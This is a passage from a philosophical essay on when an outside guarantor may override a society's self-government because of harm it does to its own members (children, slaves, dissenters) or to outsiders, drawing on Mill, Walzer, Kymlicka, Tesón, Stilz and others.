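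Kukathas concedes that children are involuntary members of their groups, and that some adults, including Hutterites, have learned to live by traditions that leave them ill-equipped for life elsewhere. In *Is Feminism Bad for Multiculturalism?* (2001), he also agrees with Okin that feminism and multiculturalism are in tension.

Okin is right that staying in a group is poor evidence of consent, especially for members with little power, but outsiders can also misjudge who consents. In *Varied Moral World*, Parekh describes Muslim girls in France and the Netherlands who freely wore the headscarf to school, partly to reassure conservative parents and partly to show white boys how they wished to be treated. Many French feminists saw only subordination. Parekh reads Okin as proposing to deny minorities group rights until they reform their cultures, which he thinks would be impractical, dangerous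 and counterproductive.

Some things a society does to its members are unacceptable even when they have a real chance to leave. A man who beats his wife can't defend himself by saying she could have left, and if she has to give up her home to get away from him, he is responsible for that loss too. Still, a guarantor should nearly always make it possible for members to leave before it considers force, because this helps those who want to go and disturbs those who want to stay much less than an invasion would.

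### Internal restrictions and external protections

Kymlicka wants to protect minority cultures without giving them power over their own dissidents. He therefore distinguishes between external protections, which defend a group against the decisions of the larger society, and internal restrictions, which stop members from questioning or changing the group's ways. He argues that liberals should accept external protections where they make groups more equal and reject internal restrictions.

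The need for external protections is easy to miss because, as Kymlicka (1998) points out in *Human Rights and Ethnocultural Justice*, a state can disempower a minority through its policies on settlement, boundaries or language without violating any member's civil or political rights. For example, it could move in enough settlers to outvote the locals. In *Two Models of Pluralism and Tolerance*, Kymlicka gives an example of an internal restriction, in which the Pueblo denied housing benefits to members who had converted to Protestantism.

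A guarantor's promise to keep outsiders away is an external protection. Under the spillover-only rule, it also leaves the society's rulers free to impose whatever internal restrictions they like. Kymlicka describes a historical system that came close to this, which he calls "a federation of theocracies". For about five centuries, the Ottoman Empire let its Greek Orthodox, Armenian Orthodox and Jewish communities, called millets, run their internal affairs with their own courts, schools and family law. The millets were far from equal to the ruling Muslims, who made them pay special taxes and wear distinctive dress, but Kymlicka thinks the arrangement probably saved the empire from wars of religion like Europe's. It did much less for dissenters, since Muslims could be punished for heresy or for abandoning their faith, and the Jewish and Christian communities limited freedom of conscience too.

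In 1856, the Ottoman rulers sided with liberal reformers and demanded that the non-Muslim millets adopt more democratic constitutions. The reformers were a small minority, and the patriarchs, though they mattered less and less, kept power. This is only one case, but it fits Kymlicka's doubts about imposing liberal rules from outside.

Kukathas gives the reasons for those doubts. National minorities, like foreign states, are political communities with their own claims to self-government. People often see attempts to impose liberal principles by force as aggression or paternalistic colonialism. Such attempts also often backfire, because liberal institutions imposed from outside tend to be unstable and short-lived. Kymlicka therefore prefers negotiation, except in cases of gross and systematic abuse such as slavery or genocide.

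Kukathas finds this position ambivalent. He says that if "rejecting" internal restrictions only means disapproving of them, it is hardly worth saying, and if it means more, it must mean intervention. This seems to overlook a third possibility. A guarantor can recognise that a restriction wrongs people, and so is a ground for acting, while denying its own standing to use force. Kukathas himself lists things a liberal society can do short of direct intervention, such as offering sanctuary to dissenters, campaigning against the practice or withdrawing its resources.

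His other, stronger objection is that an internal restriction is sometimes the only external protection a group has. Suppose that outsiders want to buy a village's land. Each villager gains by selling, but if enough of them sell, the village is gone, so the village forbids sales. Kukathas compares such restrictions to norms in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where each person does better by defecting but all end up worse off if they all defect. A guarantor can remove this reason for restricting members by keeping the buyers out itself.

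In *Culture Constrains*, Halley objects that Kymlicka rules out only intentional restrictions on members' rights and is too lenient toward policies that restrict them as a predictable side effect. The Santa Clara Pueblo in New Mexico, for example, granted membership to the children of men who married outsiders but not to the children of women who did, and in 1978 the US Supreme Court left the rule to the tribe. A woman whose children are excluded suffers the same loss whether the tribe meant to penalise her or only to limit its numbers. On the consent version, we would ask whether she had agreed to the rule, whatever the tribe's purpose.

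Outsiders can also see oppression where there is none. Peetush (2003), in *Kymlicka, Multiculturalism, and Non-Western Nations*, criticizes Kymlicka for not distinguishing between non-liberal and oppressive societies. Many Aboriginal peoples in Canada believe that land is part of who they are and is no more for sale than a person's right arm. Peetush says that these communities let members reject this view, though a liberal may see it as a restriction on choice. A guarantor should therefore look for people who object and suffer for it, because the absence of familiar liberal institutions is not enough to show imposed harm.

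Where a guarantor finds coercion, it should usually act against the coercion and leave the custom alone. In an interview with Filimon Peonidis, Kymlicka says we should find ways to stop families from forcing girls to wear the headscarf, but that banning it for everyone is repressive. He is stricter about religious courts. If they want the state to enforce their rulings, he thinks they should have to meet standards such as informed consent and due process. *Rethinking Liberal Multiculturalism* (Boucher, Guérard de Latour and Baycan-Herzog, 2023) describes a feminist proposal by Ayelet Shachar to separate the parts of a custom that concern identity from those that distribute resources. For example, a religious court might decide whether a couple is married, while a state court divides their property.

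### Members who can neither agree nor leave

All these tests of consent assume an adult who can speak for herself. Wisconsin once required children to attend school until they were sixteen. Three Amish fathers took their children out after the eighth grade, at fourteen or fifteen, and the state fined them five dollars each. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court ruled for the fathers on grounds of religious freedom. Justice William O. Douglas dissented in part. He accepted the ruling as it applied to a daughter who had testified that she shared her parents' view, but thought the court should have heard from the other children.

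Saunders treats the ability to consent as a matter of degree, so he would have some sympathy with Douglas. A fourteen-year-old may be competent to decide what to eat but not to make more important decisions. If younger children cannot validly consent, he says, any harm to them is non-consensual, and a child of six cannot emigrate either.

School exemptions also affect what we can infer from adults' decisions to stay. As Kymlicka notes, parents in such sects worry that a broader education would tempt their children to join the wider society. If less schooling makes leaving harder, the fact that most people stay is weaker evidence that they consent. The Amish can partly answer this objection because they baptise people only when they are old enough to decide, and some leave before baptism.

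Feinberg argued in a 1980 essay on the child's right to an open future that children have some rights in trust, which they cannot yet exercise but adults can violate in advance. Someone who sterilises a two-year-old girl, for example, takes away her later choice about whether to have children. No upbringing can keep every future open. A child who spends her afternoons at the violin will probably not become an Olympic gymnast, but that wouldn't justify military intervention. A guarantor needs a more modest standard, perhaps that children should grow up healthy and with enough education to make a life elsewhere.

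By this standard, two missed years of high school are a minor matter, since a bright eighteen-year-old can catch up. An education that stops at arithmetic is more serious. Okin asks what becomes of a dyslexic boy with a genius for mathematics who is born into an Ultra-Orthodox family. Refusing to treat a child's leukaemia is much worse than either, because doctors can now cure most children who have it, and a child who dies loses every future option.

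Children may count as "others" even though they live inside the border. Outsiders have a claim to protection from the laboratory because they would die from decisions they had no part in and never accepted. The same is true of the child with leukaemia. Parents normally speak for their children, and usually know and love them far better than a guarantor does. This is a good reason to defer to parents in most things, but it cannot justify letting them refuse a cure.

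Descendants raise a further difficulty. Suppose the founders of a domain adopt a constitution that nobody can amend. Their choice will affect who meets whom and when they have children, so a woman born a century later would probably not have existed without it. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. Saunders mentions it in connection with incest: a child of close relatives may have a genetic abnormality, but it does not follow that the child has been harmed, because without the incest that child would not exist. By the same reasoning, the woman cannot complain that the founders left her worse off, but she can complain about the officials who enforce the constitution against her now, because if they stopped she would still exist and would be better off.

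A guarantor can therefore often wait until there is a living person to protect, but not if the damage is irreversible. If the founders ruin the soil and their descendants go hungry a century later, the founders will be dead and it will be too late to restrain them. The guarantor would have to act at the start, for the sake of people who might never be born if it did. On the usual view, harming people means making them worse off than they would otherwise have been, so the founders' farming would harm none of these descendants. Justifying an override here requires another account of harm, or a reason that does not depend on harm to particular people.

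Animals and digital minds can also live and suffer inside a domain without having agreed to anything. Sue Donaldson and Kymlicka argue in *Zoopolis* (2011) that domesticated animals should count as fellow citizens of the societies they live in. If so, cruelty to a cow is harm that a society imposes on one of its members. If they are not members, the spillover-only rule still does not protect them, because the harm happens inside the border.

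A digital mind would be a conscious computer program, and philosophers disagree about whether one could exist. If it could, a domain of 10 million people might create a billion of them and make them miserable without affecting its neighbours. The minds could not leave unless somebody copied them out. Their makers might design them to agree to everything, which would make their agreement even weaker evidence than that of Okin's women who have learned that they are inferior. The makers could say that these minds would not exist otherwise, but that would at most excuse creating them and would not excuse tormenting them afterwards.

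Counting all of these as "others" could leave a protected society with very little protection. Parents choose a language, a diet and often a religion for children who have not consented. Saunders distinguishes a narrow version of his principle, which allows interference only with non-consensual harm, from a wide version, which allows interference whenever someone affects another person's interests without consent, even for the better. A guarantor that applied the wide version to children would have grounds to interfere with every family in the domain. Under the narrow version, parents may teach a child Finnish and take her to church, since neither harms her.

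If the guarantor adopts the narrow version, it counts only serious harm to children, such as death, maiming, and an upbringing that leaves them unable to live anywhere else. Adults in the society without medicine then keep their right to refuse treatment but have to let doctors see the children. The Amish keep their schools. Adults in any domain can go on worshipping, sharing property, fasting and taking risks together, so long as those who bear the harm agree to it. This leaves a large protected sphere, which would be far smaller if the guarantor also counted serious harm to farm animals. It would then have a ground for an override in almost every country, and only the requirements of necessity and proportionality would prevent it from sending troops to close slaughterhouses.

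## Should internal harm be left alone?

A guarantor that acted on every serious harm that some members impose on others would have grounds to override a great many societies. Several philosophers think outsiders should leave nearly all of this harm alone. They all allow exceptions, so none of them defends the pure spillover-only rule, but anyone who does needs their arguments.

### Freedom that foreigners win

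Mill asked in *A Few Words on Non-Intervention* (1859) whether a free country may help a foreign people rise against its government. His answer was "as a general rule, No" for cases where the rulers are natives who rely on native strength.

Mill's reason is mostly a prediction about whether liberty will last. He thought people show they are fit for free institutions when enough of them to win the struggle for liberty are willing to face labour and danger for it. If they do not want liberty that much, the liberty that foreigners give them "will have nothing real, nothing permanent", and some general or clique will soon abolish the new parliament or keep it for show. Mill knew the objection that nobody learns the virtues of a free citizen under a despot. He thought this objection would be conclusive if intervention really did make people free, but he believed that people had the best chance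 of learning those virtues in the struggle itself.

Mill's prediction does not always hold. West Germany and Japan became democracies under military occupation and stayed democratic afterwards, though both had had parliaments before. He also assumed that the liberators would go home, whereas a guarantor that already enforces a promise could protect the new institutions for generations. He might object, with some justification, that people who depend on such protection are not really free, but most slaves would gladly accept that dependence to escape slavery.

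Mill's test also disadvantages minorities. In the slaveholding society, free members outnumber slaves nine to one, so the slaves could be as brave as anyone and still lose. Mill accepted this point when the oppressor was foreign. He thought that England and France should have stopped Russia from helping Austria to crush the Hungarians in 1849, since even a people devoted to liberty may lose to a much stronger army. It is hard to see why the slaves' courage should count for less because the stronger army is domestic. McMahan (1996), in *Intervention and Collective Self-Determination*, adds that the balance of forces inside a country often depends on accidents. In Bosnia, the Serbs were a minority, but they had access to weapons that the Yugoslav territorial army had left behind.

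Tesón (2001), in *The Liberal Case for Humanitarian Intervention*, asks why freedom should lose its value when somebody helps us get it. Mill could answer that self-government takes practice. Staying alive does not, so his argument gives no reason to let a massacre continue. Tesón does find some truth in Mill's argument, since citizens share the responsibility for removing their tyrant. An intervener may therefore expect their cooperation and should make sure that the victims welcome its help.

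Mill classed any government that relies on foreign support to stay in power as a foreign one. If a guarantor's border guards stop rifles from reaching the slaves but let the masters buy as many as they like, the guarantor is helping to hold the slaves down, and Mill's reason for staying out no longer applies.

### Guarantors with bad motives

Mill applied non-intervention only to "civilized peoples". In a passage of the essay that also circulates separately as *On the Treatment of Barbarous Nations*, he argued that barbarians would not reciprocate and that conquest was likely to do them good, as he thought it had in Roman Gaul and Spain. He concluded that they had "no rights as a nation", except a right to treatment that would fit them to become one as early as possible.

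Mill had worked for the East India Company, which governed much of India until the British state took over in 1858. *John Stuart Mill on the Suez Canal and the limits of self-defence* (Beaumont, 2024) calls the harm principle's exclusion of backward societies the "civilization clause". Scholars now study the clause's role in Mill's views on British rule in India, which he discussed in the middle of the essay.

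Mill's exclusion is some of the best evidence for adopting the spillover-only rule as a precaution. He cared about liberty more than almost anyone, yet he judged whole continents unfit to govern themselves, and that judgement served his employer's interests. A guarantor's experts could easily make a similar judgement that suits the guarantor. McMahan says that in most military interventions the intervening state acts entirely for its own interests, and that even a well-motivated one is almost certain to exploit its advantage. Ruling out internal harm as a ground for overriding the promise would remove one pretext for such a guarantor to intervene.

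A guarantor forbidden to intervene over internal harm would still have other pretexts for intervening. While Mill was writing, the British prime minister Lord Palmerston opposed the Suez Canal because he feared that it would help France to detach Egypt from Turkey and threaten British India. According to Beaumont, Palmerston pressed the Ottoman sultan to veto the project, and Mill thought this immoral. Palmerston was objecting to what he saw as harm to outsiders. Rulers have bad motives too, and they are closer to their victims than a guarantor is. Forbidding intervention over internal harm is therefore worthwhile only if guarantors would abuse the power to rescue more than rulers abuse their immunity, which probably depends on the guarantor.

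### Walzer's presumption of "fit"

The American political theorist Michael Walzer took up Mill's doctrine in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) but dropped its exclusion of "barbarians". The philosophers Richard Wasserstrom, Gerald Doppelt, Charles Beitz and David Luban complained that the book put the rights of states above those of individuals. Walzer replied in *The Moral Standing of States* (1980).

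He argued that outsiders know too little about a country's history, loyalties and resentments to judge how its people regard their government. They must therefore presume a "fit" between the community and its government unless the lack of one is "radically apparent". They must also presume that citizens would resist an invasion.

A state can be illegitimate to its own citizens and still have a right against foreign intervention. The citizens of a tyranny may rebel, but they may also decide not to, perhaps because they expect to lose or feel some loyalty to their leaders. Foreigners who invade on their behalf make that decision for them.

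Walzer's main example is Nicaragua. The Sandinista rebels lost their first campaign against the Somoza government in September 1978. Over the following months they rearmed and brought other groups into their front by committing themselves to a certain kind of regime. They won in 1979. Luban thought that foreigners should have stepped in to prevent the first defeat. Walzer answers that this would have cut the bargaining short, and that the intervening state and the faction it favoured would have designed the new regime. That would have been a real loss, but letting the bargaining continue meant a second campaign in which Nicaraguans died.

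Doppelt objected that if the outcome reflects only which side has more guns, there is no more reason to call it self-determination than if foreign troops had taken part. Walzer replied that soldiers come from families and villages and will not fight long for a regime with no social support, though he admitted that the support may be ignorant or bewildered. In a line that Tesón quotes, Luban wrote that a government fits its people "the way the sole of a boot fits a human face". He thought, in *The Romance of the Nation State*, that Walzer's picture of a unified people glossed over repression and class conflict.

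The meaning of "fit" also shifts. Beitz (2009) notes in *The Moral Standing of States Revisited* that Walzer first treats it as something outsiders should presume, then as the test of whether a state is legitimate, and later as a fact that can hold even when a state is "objectively illegitimate".

Lee (2012), in *Sovereignty and human rights*, separates the argument that outsiders are ignorant, and so should assume that a government fits its people, from the argument that people have a right to the common life they have made together. This right keeps foreigners out even when the state violates members' other rights. Information weakens only the argument from ignorance. Lee cites Beitz's reply that anyone with a basic knowledge of the politics can see that many authoritarian regimes in the developing world did not grow out of widely shared local traditions. A guarantor with resident inspectors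 and twenty years of interviews could hardly plead ignorance, so defending the spillover-only rule against it requires the argument from the right to a common life.

### Walzer's exceptions

Walzer permits foreign military intervention in three cases: to help a national community that is already fighting to free itself from a state it shares with others, to counter another power's intervention in a civil war, and to stop a government from massacring or enslaving its own people. He later added the expulsion of very large numbers of people to the third case, with India's 1971 intervention in East Pakistan in mind.

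Only the exception for massacre, enslavement and expulsion rests on internal harm. McMahan points out that the other two exceptions follow from self-determination itself. A nation fighting for independence is a separate community under what amounts to foreign rule, and a counter-intervention restores a balance that outsiders have upset.

McMahan thinks this leaves out some cases. He imagines a country, Gamma, where two intermingled peoples are fighting for control of the whole territory. The Alphas want to assimilate the Betas or make them second-class citizens, while the Betas would respect the Alphas' culture. Neither side wants to secede, so Walzer's exception for national liberation does not apply. But people need some unity, such as a wish to live together, before they can share one right of self-determination, and the Alphas and Betas have very little. If the Betas won, both peoples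 could govern much of their own lives, so intervening on the Betas' side might promote self-determination overall. It is also far from obvious that the masters and slaves in the slaveholding society form one community that outsiders could wrong by intervening.

### The Swedish chemical

Walzer devised a thought experiment that sets aside the harm done by using force. Revolutionaries take power in an imaginary Algeria, promising a secular democracy with equal rights, but the result is a military dictatorship and religious "republic" that brutally represses its opponents and returns women to their traditional subordination. The regime has deep roots in Algerian history and culture. Sweden has a chemical that, if added to the water, would turn all Algerians into Swedish-style social democrats. They would forget their own religious and political culture without any sense of loss, and would gain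 the knowledge and the will to build a state that respected everybody's rights.

Walzer imagines that Sweden has a chemical that could turn Algerians into Swedish-style social democrats. Sweden means well, and nobody would die. Mill thought foreigners could not give a people the love of liberty, but the chemical would do so. Walzer himself prefers Swedish social democracy, yet he is certain that the Swedes should not use the chemical, because the Algerians' religion and politics have value for them even though no individual chose them from a range of alternatives. He accepts the apparent paradox that the Algerians have a right to "a state within which their rights are violated".

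Most readers will probably agree with Walzer that using the chemical would be wrong, but the example supports the rights of communities less than he thinks. It would also be wrong to slip the drug into one man's coffee in Stockholm, because it would replace his convictions without his consent. The Algerians' gratitude afterwards would not show that the plan was right, since the drug would cause that too. The wrong done to each Algerian is enough to condemn the plan, so we don't need to appeal to a right of the community.

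We can test whether the community has a claim of its own by changing the chemical's effect. Suppose it leaves every belief and memory alone and only numbs a policeman's arm when he raises it to beat a peaceful dissident. The government can still preach and broadcast, women who want the traditional life can still live it, and the dissidents have lost nothing they had a right to. Sweden's part in this is still troubling, because Algerians have not decided how their own police should behave. But that complaint is much weaker, and it would be odd for the policeman to make it.

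The political theorist Lucia Rafanelli argues that foreign influence varies in how much it controls people and how far it interferes with political institutions, and that the usual objections to intervention do not apply to all of it. These distinctions help explain the difference between Walzer's chemical, which gives Sweden almost total control over what Algerians think and want, and the numbing version, which controls very little beyond the beating.

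Walzer says that a feminist or democratic movement in Algeria would make no difference, since foreigners cannot judge such a movement's strength or treat it as a substitute for the whole people. The first reason assumes that foreigners are ignorant, which the rest of his example does not, so it would not apply to well-informed Swedes, but the second still would. Even if Sweden knew that the feminists would win in thirty years, Algerians would have reason to want to get there by arguing with one another. But the Algerian women whom the regime beats in the meantime have a reason not to wait.

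### Protection that depends on respect for rights

Walzer's critics make a state's immunity depend on how it treats people. Luban, in *Just War and Human Rights*, holds that outsiders owe non-intervention only to legitimate states. Walzer reports that Luban would allow a proportionate war for security and subsistence but not for democracy or social justice, and that Doppelt and perhaps Beitz would go further. Wasserstrom asked how an attack aimed narrowly at a government could take away rights that the government had already taken.

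Tesón defends a similar view by comparison with a federation. If a provincial government were slaughtering an ethnic group, hardly anyone would object in principle to sending federal troops to stop it, even if this meant civil war. Yet many people object when the same troops cross an international border to stop the same slaughter. He thinks that borders, which are mostly products of past aggression, cannot make so much difference. The comparison suits a guarantor even better than a neighbouring state, since a guarantor already has something like federal authority over the domains it protects.

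Tesón also rejects the idea that an intervener needs the majority's support, because the majority may be taking part in the persecution. If someone is strapped down in a torture chamber, another citizen cannot refuse help on the victim's behalf by citing the community's interests. That seems right, but Tesón gives too little attention to bystanders. A baker who has never harmed anyone can't veto the rescue of a slave, but she can object on her own account to a shell that lands on the bakery. She is objecting to the harm done by the override, and would have no such objection if the guarantor could free the slaves without shelling anyone.

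Walzer replies that his critics' principle licenses foreign officials today, and perhaps "global bureaucrats" tomorrow, to enforce rights in other people's countries. He argues that rights also settle who may decide things, and that a communal right gives political choices to the people of a place. He warns that politics is often brutal inside countries and that we should expect the same of global politics, where people would have nowhere to flee and no other system to point to. This is a strong reason for caution about any guarantor that can override every society on earth. If it adopted a terrible theory of the good life, its victims could not seek refuge under another government, as the victims of a single government sometimes can.

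In practice, Tesón and Walzer are closer than this exchange suggests. Tesón thinks that many non-liberal governments are illegitimate but that force is justified only in cases "beyond the pale", such as mass murder, widespread torture or the collapse of all order. Walzer says his theory would permit intervention against governments that murder or starve their people. They differ most over governments that torture many of their opponents but commit no massacres.

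### A collective right to do wrong

The political theorist Anna Stilz offers a reason for restraint that would apply even to an honest and well-informed guarantor. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argued in 1981 that a person can have a right to do something wrong, meaning that others may not stop them. A rich man who gives nothing to a neighbour in need behaves badly, but the neighbour may not take his money. In *Reply to My Critics* (2021), Stilz claims that states similarly sometimes have a right against interference even when their decisions are unjust, because their members have an important interest in governing themselves through a legitimate procedure.

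Not every regime qualifies. In *Territoriality, Sovereignty and Secession*, an interview with Morales-Gálvez, Stilz discusses her three conditions for legitimate authority over a territory: rightful occupancy, basic justice and self-determination. The slaveholding society fails the basic justice condition, but a democracy that sets an unfair inheritance tax or underfunds its rural schools could meet it.

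In *Do Legitimate States Have a Right to Do Wrong?*, Wellman (2021) doubts that the right extends this far. He argues that a person's right to do wrong covers permissible acts that show poor character, but not acts that violate other people's rights. On his view, a legislature that treats a minority unjustly is more like a thief, who violates rights, than a miser, who only shows poor character. He also thinks that the value of self-determination cannot justify a state's right to commit such injustices, and that even if it could, the right would cover only injustices against the state's own citizens. Wellman offers this last position only as a fallback, but it would give legitimate states almost exactly the spillover-only rule.

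Stilz's best answer, in a sentence of her book that Wellman quotes, is that someone may have the correct view about justice and still lack the right to enforce it. A guarantor that always knew the fairest inheritance tax and corrected every parliament that got it wrong would improve the law each time, but after a few years the parliaments would have nothing left to decide, and citizens would have no reason to argue about taxes with one another. If self-government is worth anything, people must be able to make some unjust decisions and reverse them themselves. This argument is persuasive where the losers can vote, organise and win next time, but it does not protect a society from being overridden if it has taken those powers away from them.

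### What would restrain a perfect guarantor?

If a guarantor knew everything relevant, had good motives and could act without hurting anyone, most of the case for leaving internal harm alone would disappear.

| Argument | What it depends on | Does it restrain a perfect guarantor? |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom from outside does not last (Mill) | Limits on what force can achieve | No, if the guarantor can sustain the new institutions |
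| Guarantors invent pretexts | Bad motives | No |
| Outsiders misjudge the "fit" (Walzer) | Ignorance | No |
| Wars do more harm than good (McMahan) | Cost | No |
| A world power leaves no refuge (Walzer) | The chance that it goes wrong | No, but nobody could be sure it would stay perfect |
| Political choices belong to the people of a place (Walzer) | The value of deciding together | Yes, where members can take part |
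| Legitimate states may decide unjustly (Stilz) | The value of a legitimate procedure | Yes, where there is basic justice |

Both surviving arguments are arguments for protecting people who govern themselves together, so neither gives a reason to leave slaves to their masters. A defender of the pure spillover-only rule therefore has to argue that guarantors are ignorant, costly or untrustworthy, and so bad at telling slavery from lesser wrongs that they should not act even against slavery.

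### Why make an exception for atrocities?

Walzer explains the atrocity exception by reversing his usual presumption that a government fits its community. When a government massacres or enslaves people, he argues, outsiders should assume that it does not fit the community or that there is no community. McMahan instead reads Walzer as saying that the right of self-determination still exists but the abuse can outweigh it.

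The choice affects what a guarantor may do once it has intervened. If the slaveholding society has no common life, no part of it has a claim to protection. But its nine million free people plainly have a common life, and Lee objects that a military attack would probably damage it whatever their government had done. It seems better to say that the society keeps its claim to everything except slavery, and that the guarantor may do only what is needed to free the slaves.

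McMahan thinks the reason to wait for atrocities before intervening, even though lesser harm is also wrong, is the harm that war does. A parent may have a right to punish a child somewhat too harshly without interference, but that right has limits. A community's right of self-determination is also limited, since a government that harms its citizens is not like a person harming himself. That right therefore stops ruling out intervention well before the harm amounts to massacre, but an army may still do more harm than the government it removes.

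On this account, the threshold for an override rises with the harm the override would do. Suppose that a regime kills 50 dissidents a year. If removing it would kill 20,000 people, it would take 400 years for the deaths prevented to equal the deaths caused. If removing it would kill 100, it would take two. If a guarantor could disarm the secret police overnight, concern about such deaths would give it no reason to wait for a massacre. Doyle (2009), in *A Few Words on Mill, Walzer, and Nonintervention*, also stresses consequences. He concludes that the case for intervention should go beyond Walzer's three exceptions, but that it needs better criteria for when intervention will do more good than harm.

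Atrocities are also harder to mistake for something else. Suppose that 10 of 200 societies are bad enough to justify an override, and that the guarantor's analysts identify nine of them but also wrongly condemn a tenth of the other 190. They would be wrong about 19 of the 28 societies they condemned. Now suppose that they look only for mass enslavement, which 10 of the societies practise, and that they again find nine but wrongly accuse only one innocent society in a thousand. About 2 percent of their accusations would be false. Walzer argues that outsiders may wonder whether people in another culture mind living under a king, but can always assume that the victims of murder, slavery and mass expulsion condemn what is happening to them.

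The line is not perfectly sharp. Walzer wants a line partly because people often describe ordinary oppression as enslavement, as in the Marxist phrase "wage slavery". But he loosened it himself during apartheid, when he wrote that if black South Africans really were effectively slaves, foreigners could intervene for them just as they could for legal slaves.

In most respects, slavery differs from ordinary oppression only in degree. A labourer in debt to a landlord may work nearly as long as a slave for nearly as little, and may be almost as unable to leave. But Walzer adds in a footnote that we should not think of slaves as participants in any process of self-determination. If he is right, slavery differs in kind, at least for his argument, because leaving a society alone lets its members work things out among themselves, and slaves have no part in that. Even a perfect guarantor could then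 have a reason to free the slaves but leave the inheritance tax alone.

Walzer's argument faces a problem because people other than slaves can also be shut out of political life. A government can ban a minority from voting, meeting, publishing and leaving without enslaving or killing anyone. The women of his imaginary Algeria might be in nearly this position, and if they are, it is difficult to call the regime the choice of the Algerian people. His reason for protecting political communities therefore supports a lower threshold for intervention than his list of atrocities does. The higher threshold is still sensible for a guarantor that makes mistakes and uses bombs.

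If slavery excludes a person from self-government, it does so whether the society has one slave or a million. A single slave held in a cellar therefore gives the guarantor the same kind of ground for an override as a million would, although sending an army would be absurd if two police officers could free that person. Freeing a million slaves can justify a much more destructive override because many more people stand to gain from it.

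The children in the society without medicine are a harder case. Suppose that 125,000 are born each year and one in ten dies for want of treatment. Those 12,500 deaths a year are more than in many massacres, but nobody is trying to kill the children. If the exception covered only deliberate killing, the guarantor would have to let them die. Walzer's remark about governments that starve their people suggests a broader exception, since elders who turn doctors away at the border resemble officials who keep food from the hungry. The guarantor could help without overthrowing anyone, and could begin by insisting that the elders let the doctors in.

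## What counts as harm to outsiders?

A doctor who enters the medicine-free society to save a child's life is responding to internal harm. If the doctor enters to stop measles from spreading to the neighbours, even a defender of the pure spillover-only rule might accept the intervention. A guarantor that wants to interfere therefore has a reason to look for effects on outsiders, and it will nearly always find some. The rule protects a society only if most of those effects do not count as harm.

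### The objection that everything spills over

Mill knew that a drunkard's ruin hurts his family and employer, and he stated the general objection himself: "No person is an entirely isolated being". Even someone who harms nobody directly may set an example that others copy.

James Fitzjames Stephen pressed the objection in *Liberty, Equality, Fraternity*, first published as newspaper articles in 1872 and 1873. According to Liberty Fund's *Stephen's Critique of Mill's Idea of Liberty* (1993), Stephen rejected any simple principle of liberty and wanted to weigh the advantages and disadvantages of compulsion case by case. He did want law and public opinion to respect privacy. Regulating a family's affairs by force, he wrote, is like trying to pull an eyelash out of someone's eye with tongs. But this is mainly an argument that force is too clumsy for the task. A guarantor that could intervene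 precisely would have much less reason to stay out, so Stephen's method gives a society little protection against one.

By the 1990s, people on all sides of American politics were arguing in terms of harm. Harcourt (1999), in *The Collapse of the Harm Principle*, describes how campaigners against drinking, pornography and prostitution stopped calling these things immoral and started calling them harmful. In November 1998, fourteen Chicago neighbourhoods voted to close their liquor stores and bars, and Mayor Richard Daley said people were voting for things like home values and children. Opponents of such campaigns who had once called smoking marijuana a victimless crime now talked about the harm done by the war on drugs. Harcourt concludes that the harm principle no longer rules much out, since someone can find non-trivial harm in almost anything, and that it offers no way to compare one harm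 with another. Smith (2004), in *The Hollowness of the Harm Principle*, argues for abandoning the principle, partly because it gives advocates an unearned rhetorical advantage.

A guarantor would hear the same kinds of claims. Outsiders who detest polygamy could say that it spreads disease, lowers wages and drives young men across the border, and some of this might be true. Harcourt notes that Feinberg's version of the principle excludes minor harms and takes account of how likely harms are and how they add up. But it does not settle which of two serious harms matters more, and Feinberg admitted that legislators must use their own fallible judgment. A guarantor would compare such harms when deciding whether intervention is proportionate, so a rule about the grounds for intervening does not have to settle the question. The rule has a more serious problem if every effect on outsiders counts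 as a harm.

Beitz raised a similar objection about states. Walzer quotes him as calling the claim that states are "relatively self-enclosed arenas of political development" an "evident falsity". Walzer replies that perfect enclosure has probably never existed and that relative enclosure is enough. He argues that colonial peoples would hardly care so much about independence if local politics made little difference. He cites Yugoslavia, Cuba and revolutionary Iran as evidence that a decision made inside a country can change its direction in a way that no foreign decision can, except a decision to invade.

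Walzer is right about this, but his reply concerns how much outsiders shape a society, while the spillover-only rule depends on how much a society affects outsiders. A country can control its own fate and still pollute its neighbour's river. Iranians made their own revolution, and it also helped to more than double the world price of oil. Relative enclosure makes self-government worth protecting, but a guarantor still needs a way to tell which effects on outsiders are harms.

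### Effects, setbacks and wrongs

The political theorist John Rees distinguished affecting people from affecting their interests. As Ten explains in The Victorian Web's *The Traditional Interpretation*, an act may affect me only because I am unusually sensitive, but whether it affects my interests depends on some standard of what is important. If a domain paints its harbour bright orange, it affects a sailor who hates orange but does not set back his interests. Moving the buoys that mark a reef would threaten his interests, because he could drown.

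Rees thought that interests depend on social recognition. The philosopher Richard Wollheim objected that the protection Mill's principle gives would then vary from one society to another and expand only when prevailing norms changed. The problem is worse between societies, because somebody has to choose whose norms to use. Outsiders applying their own norms can claim an interest in living in a pious world, and a domain applying its own can deny that its neighbours have any interest in clean water. Ted Honderich proposed asking instead what people's interests ought to be, and using the principle of utility to answer. But as Ten points out, it would then have been simpler for Mill to apply utility directly.

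Saunders sees no reason why interests must be socially recognised, and a guarantor could use a standard that people of different religions can all check. McLeod, Shaw and Tanyi, in *Needs, harms, and liberalism*, base harm on needs, which they distinguish from attitudes. Roughly, a living thing is harmed when damage to its body, or conditions around it, impair its capacity to meet its needs. For people, they add the capacities to judge what is just and to form an idea of a good life. People can be mistaken about their needs. Someone may feel well while lead builds up in his blood, or be furious without being harmed. McLeod and colleagues also observe that manipulative people can fake offence more easily than harm, and a guarantor can check for some harms, such as lead poisoning, with a blood test. An outsider who loses a yacht may not count as harmed on this account, but a guarantor should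 probably not override a society over such a loss anyway.

A setback alone is not enough either. In *Harm to Others* (1984), Feinberg counted a setback to someone's interests as harm under his principle only if it also wronged them. A shipyard that loses a contract to a better shipyard suffers a setback but is not wronged. People can also be wronged without a setback, as when a domain's surveyors cross a neighbour's empty field at night and leave no trace. Tadros (2011), in *Harm, Sovereignty, and Prohibition*, considers the suggestion that the criminal law should cover only wrongful interference with the sovereignty of others, and concludes that it is partly true but not a valid principle. The surveyors have interfered with someone's sovereignty, but a letter of protest would be a sufficient response.

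To decide whether a setback wrongs outsiders, a guarantor can ask whether it would enforce the same claim against every society, including those it favours. Mill rejected "the logic of persecutors", who think that they may persecute others because they are right but that nobody may persecute them. If the foreign shipyard had a claim to keep its customers, the domain's shipyard would have one too, and neither could bid for the other's contracts. But every society can respect its neighbours' claim to unpoisoned water. This claim does not depend on blame, so the guarantor may stop a domain that poisons a river through an honest mistake about geology, though it should first explain the mistake.

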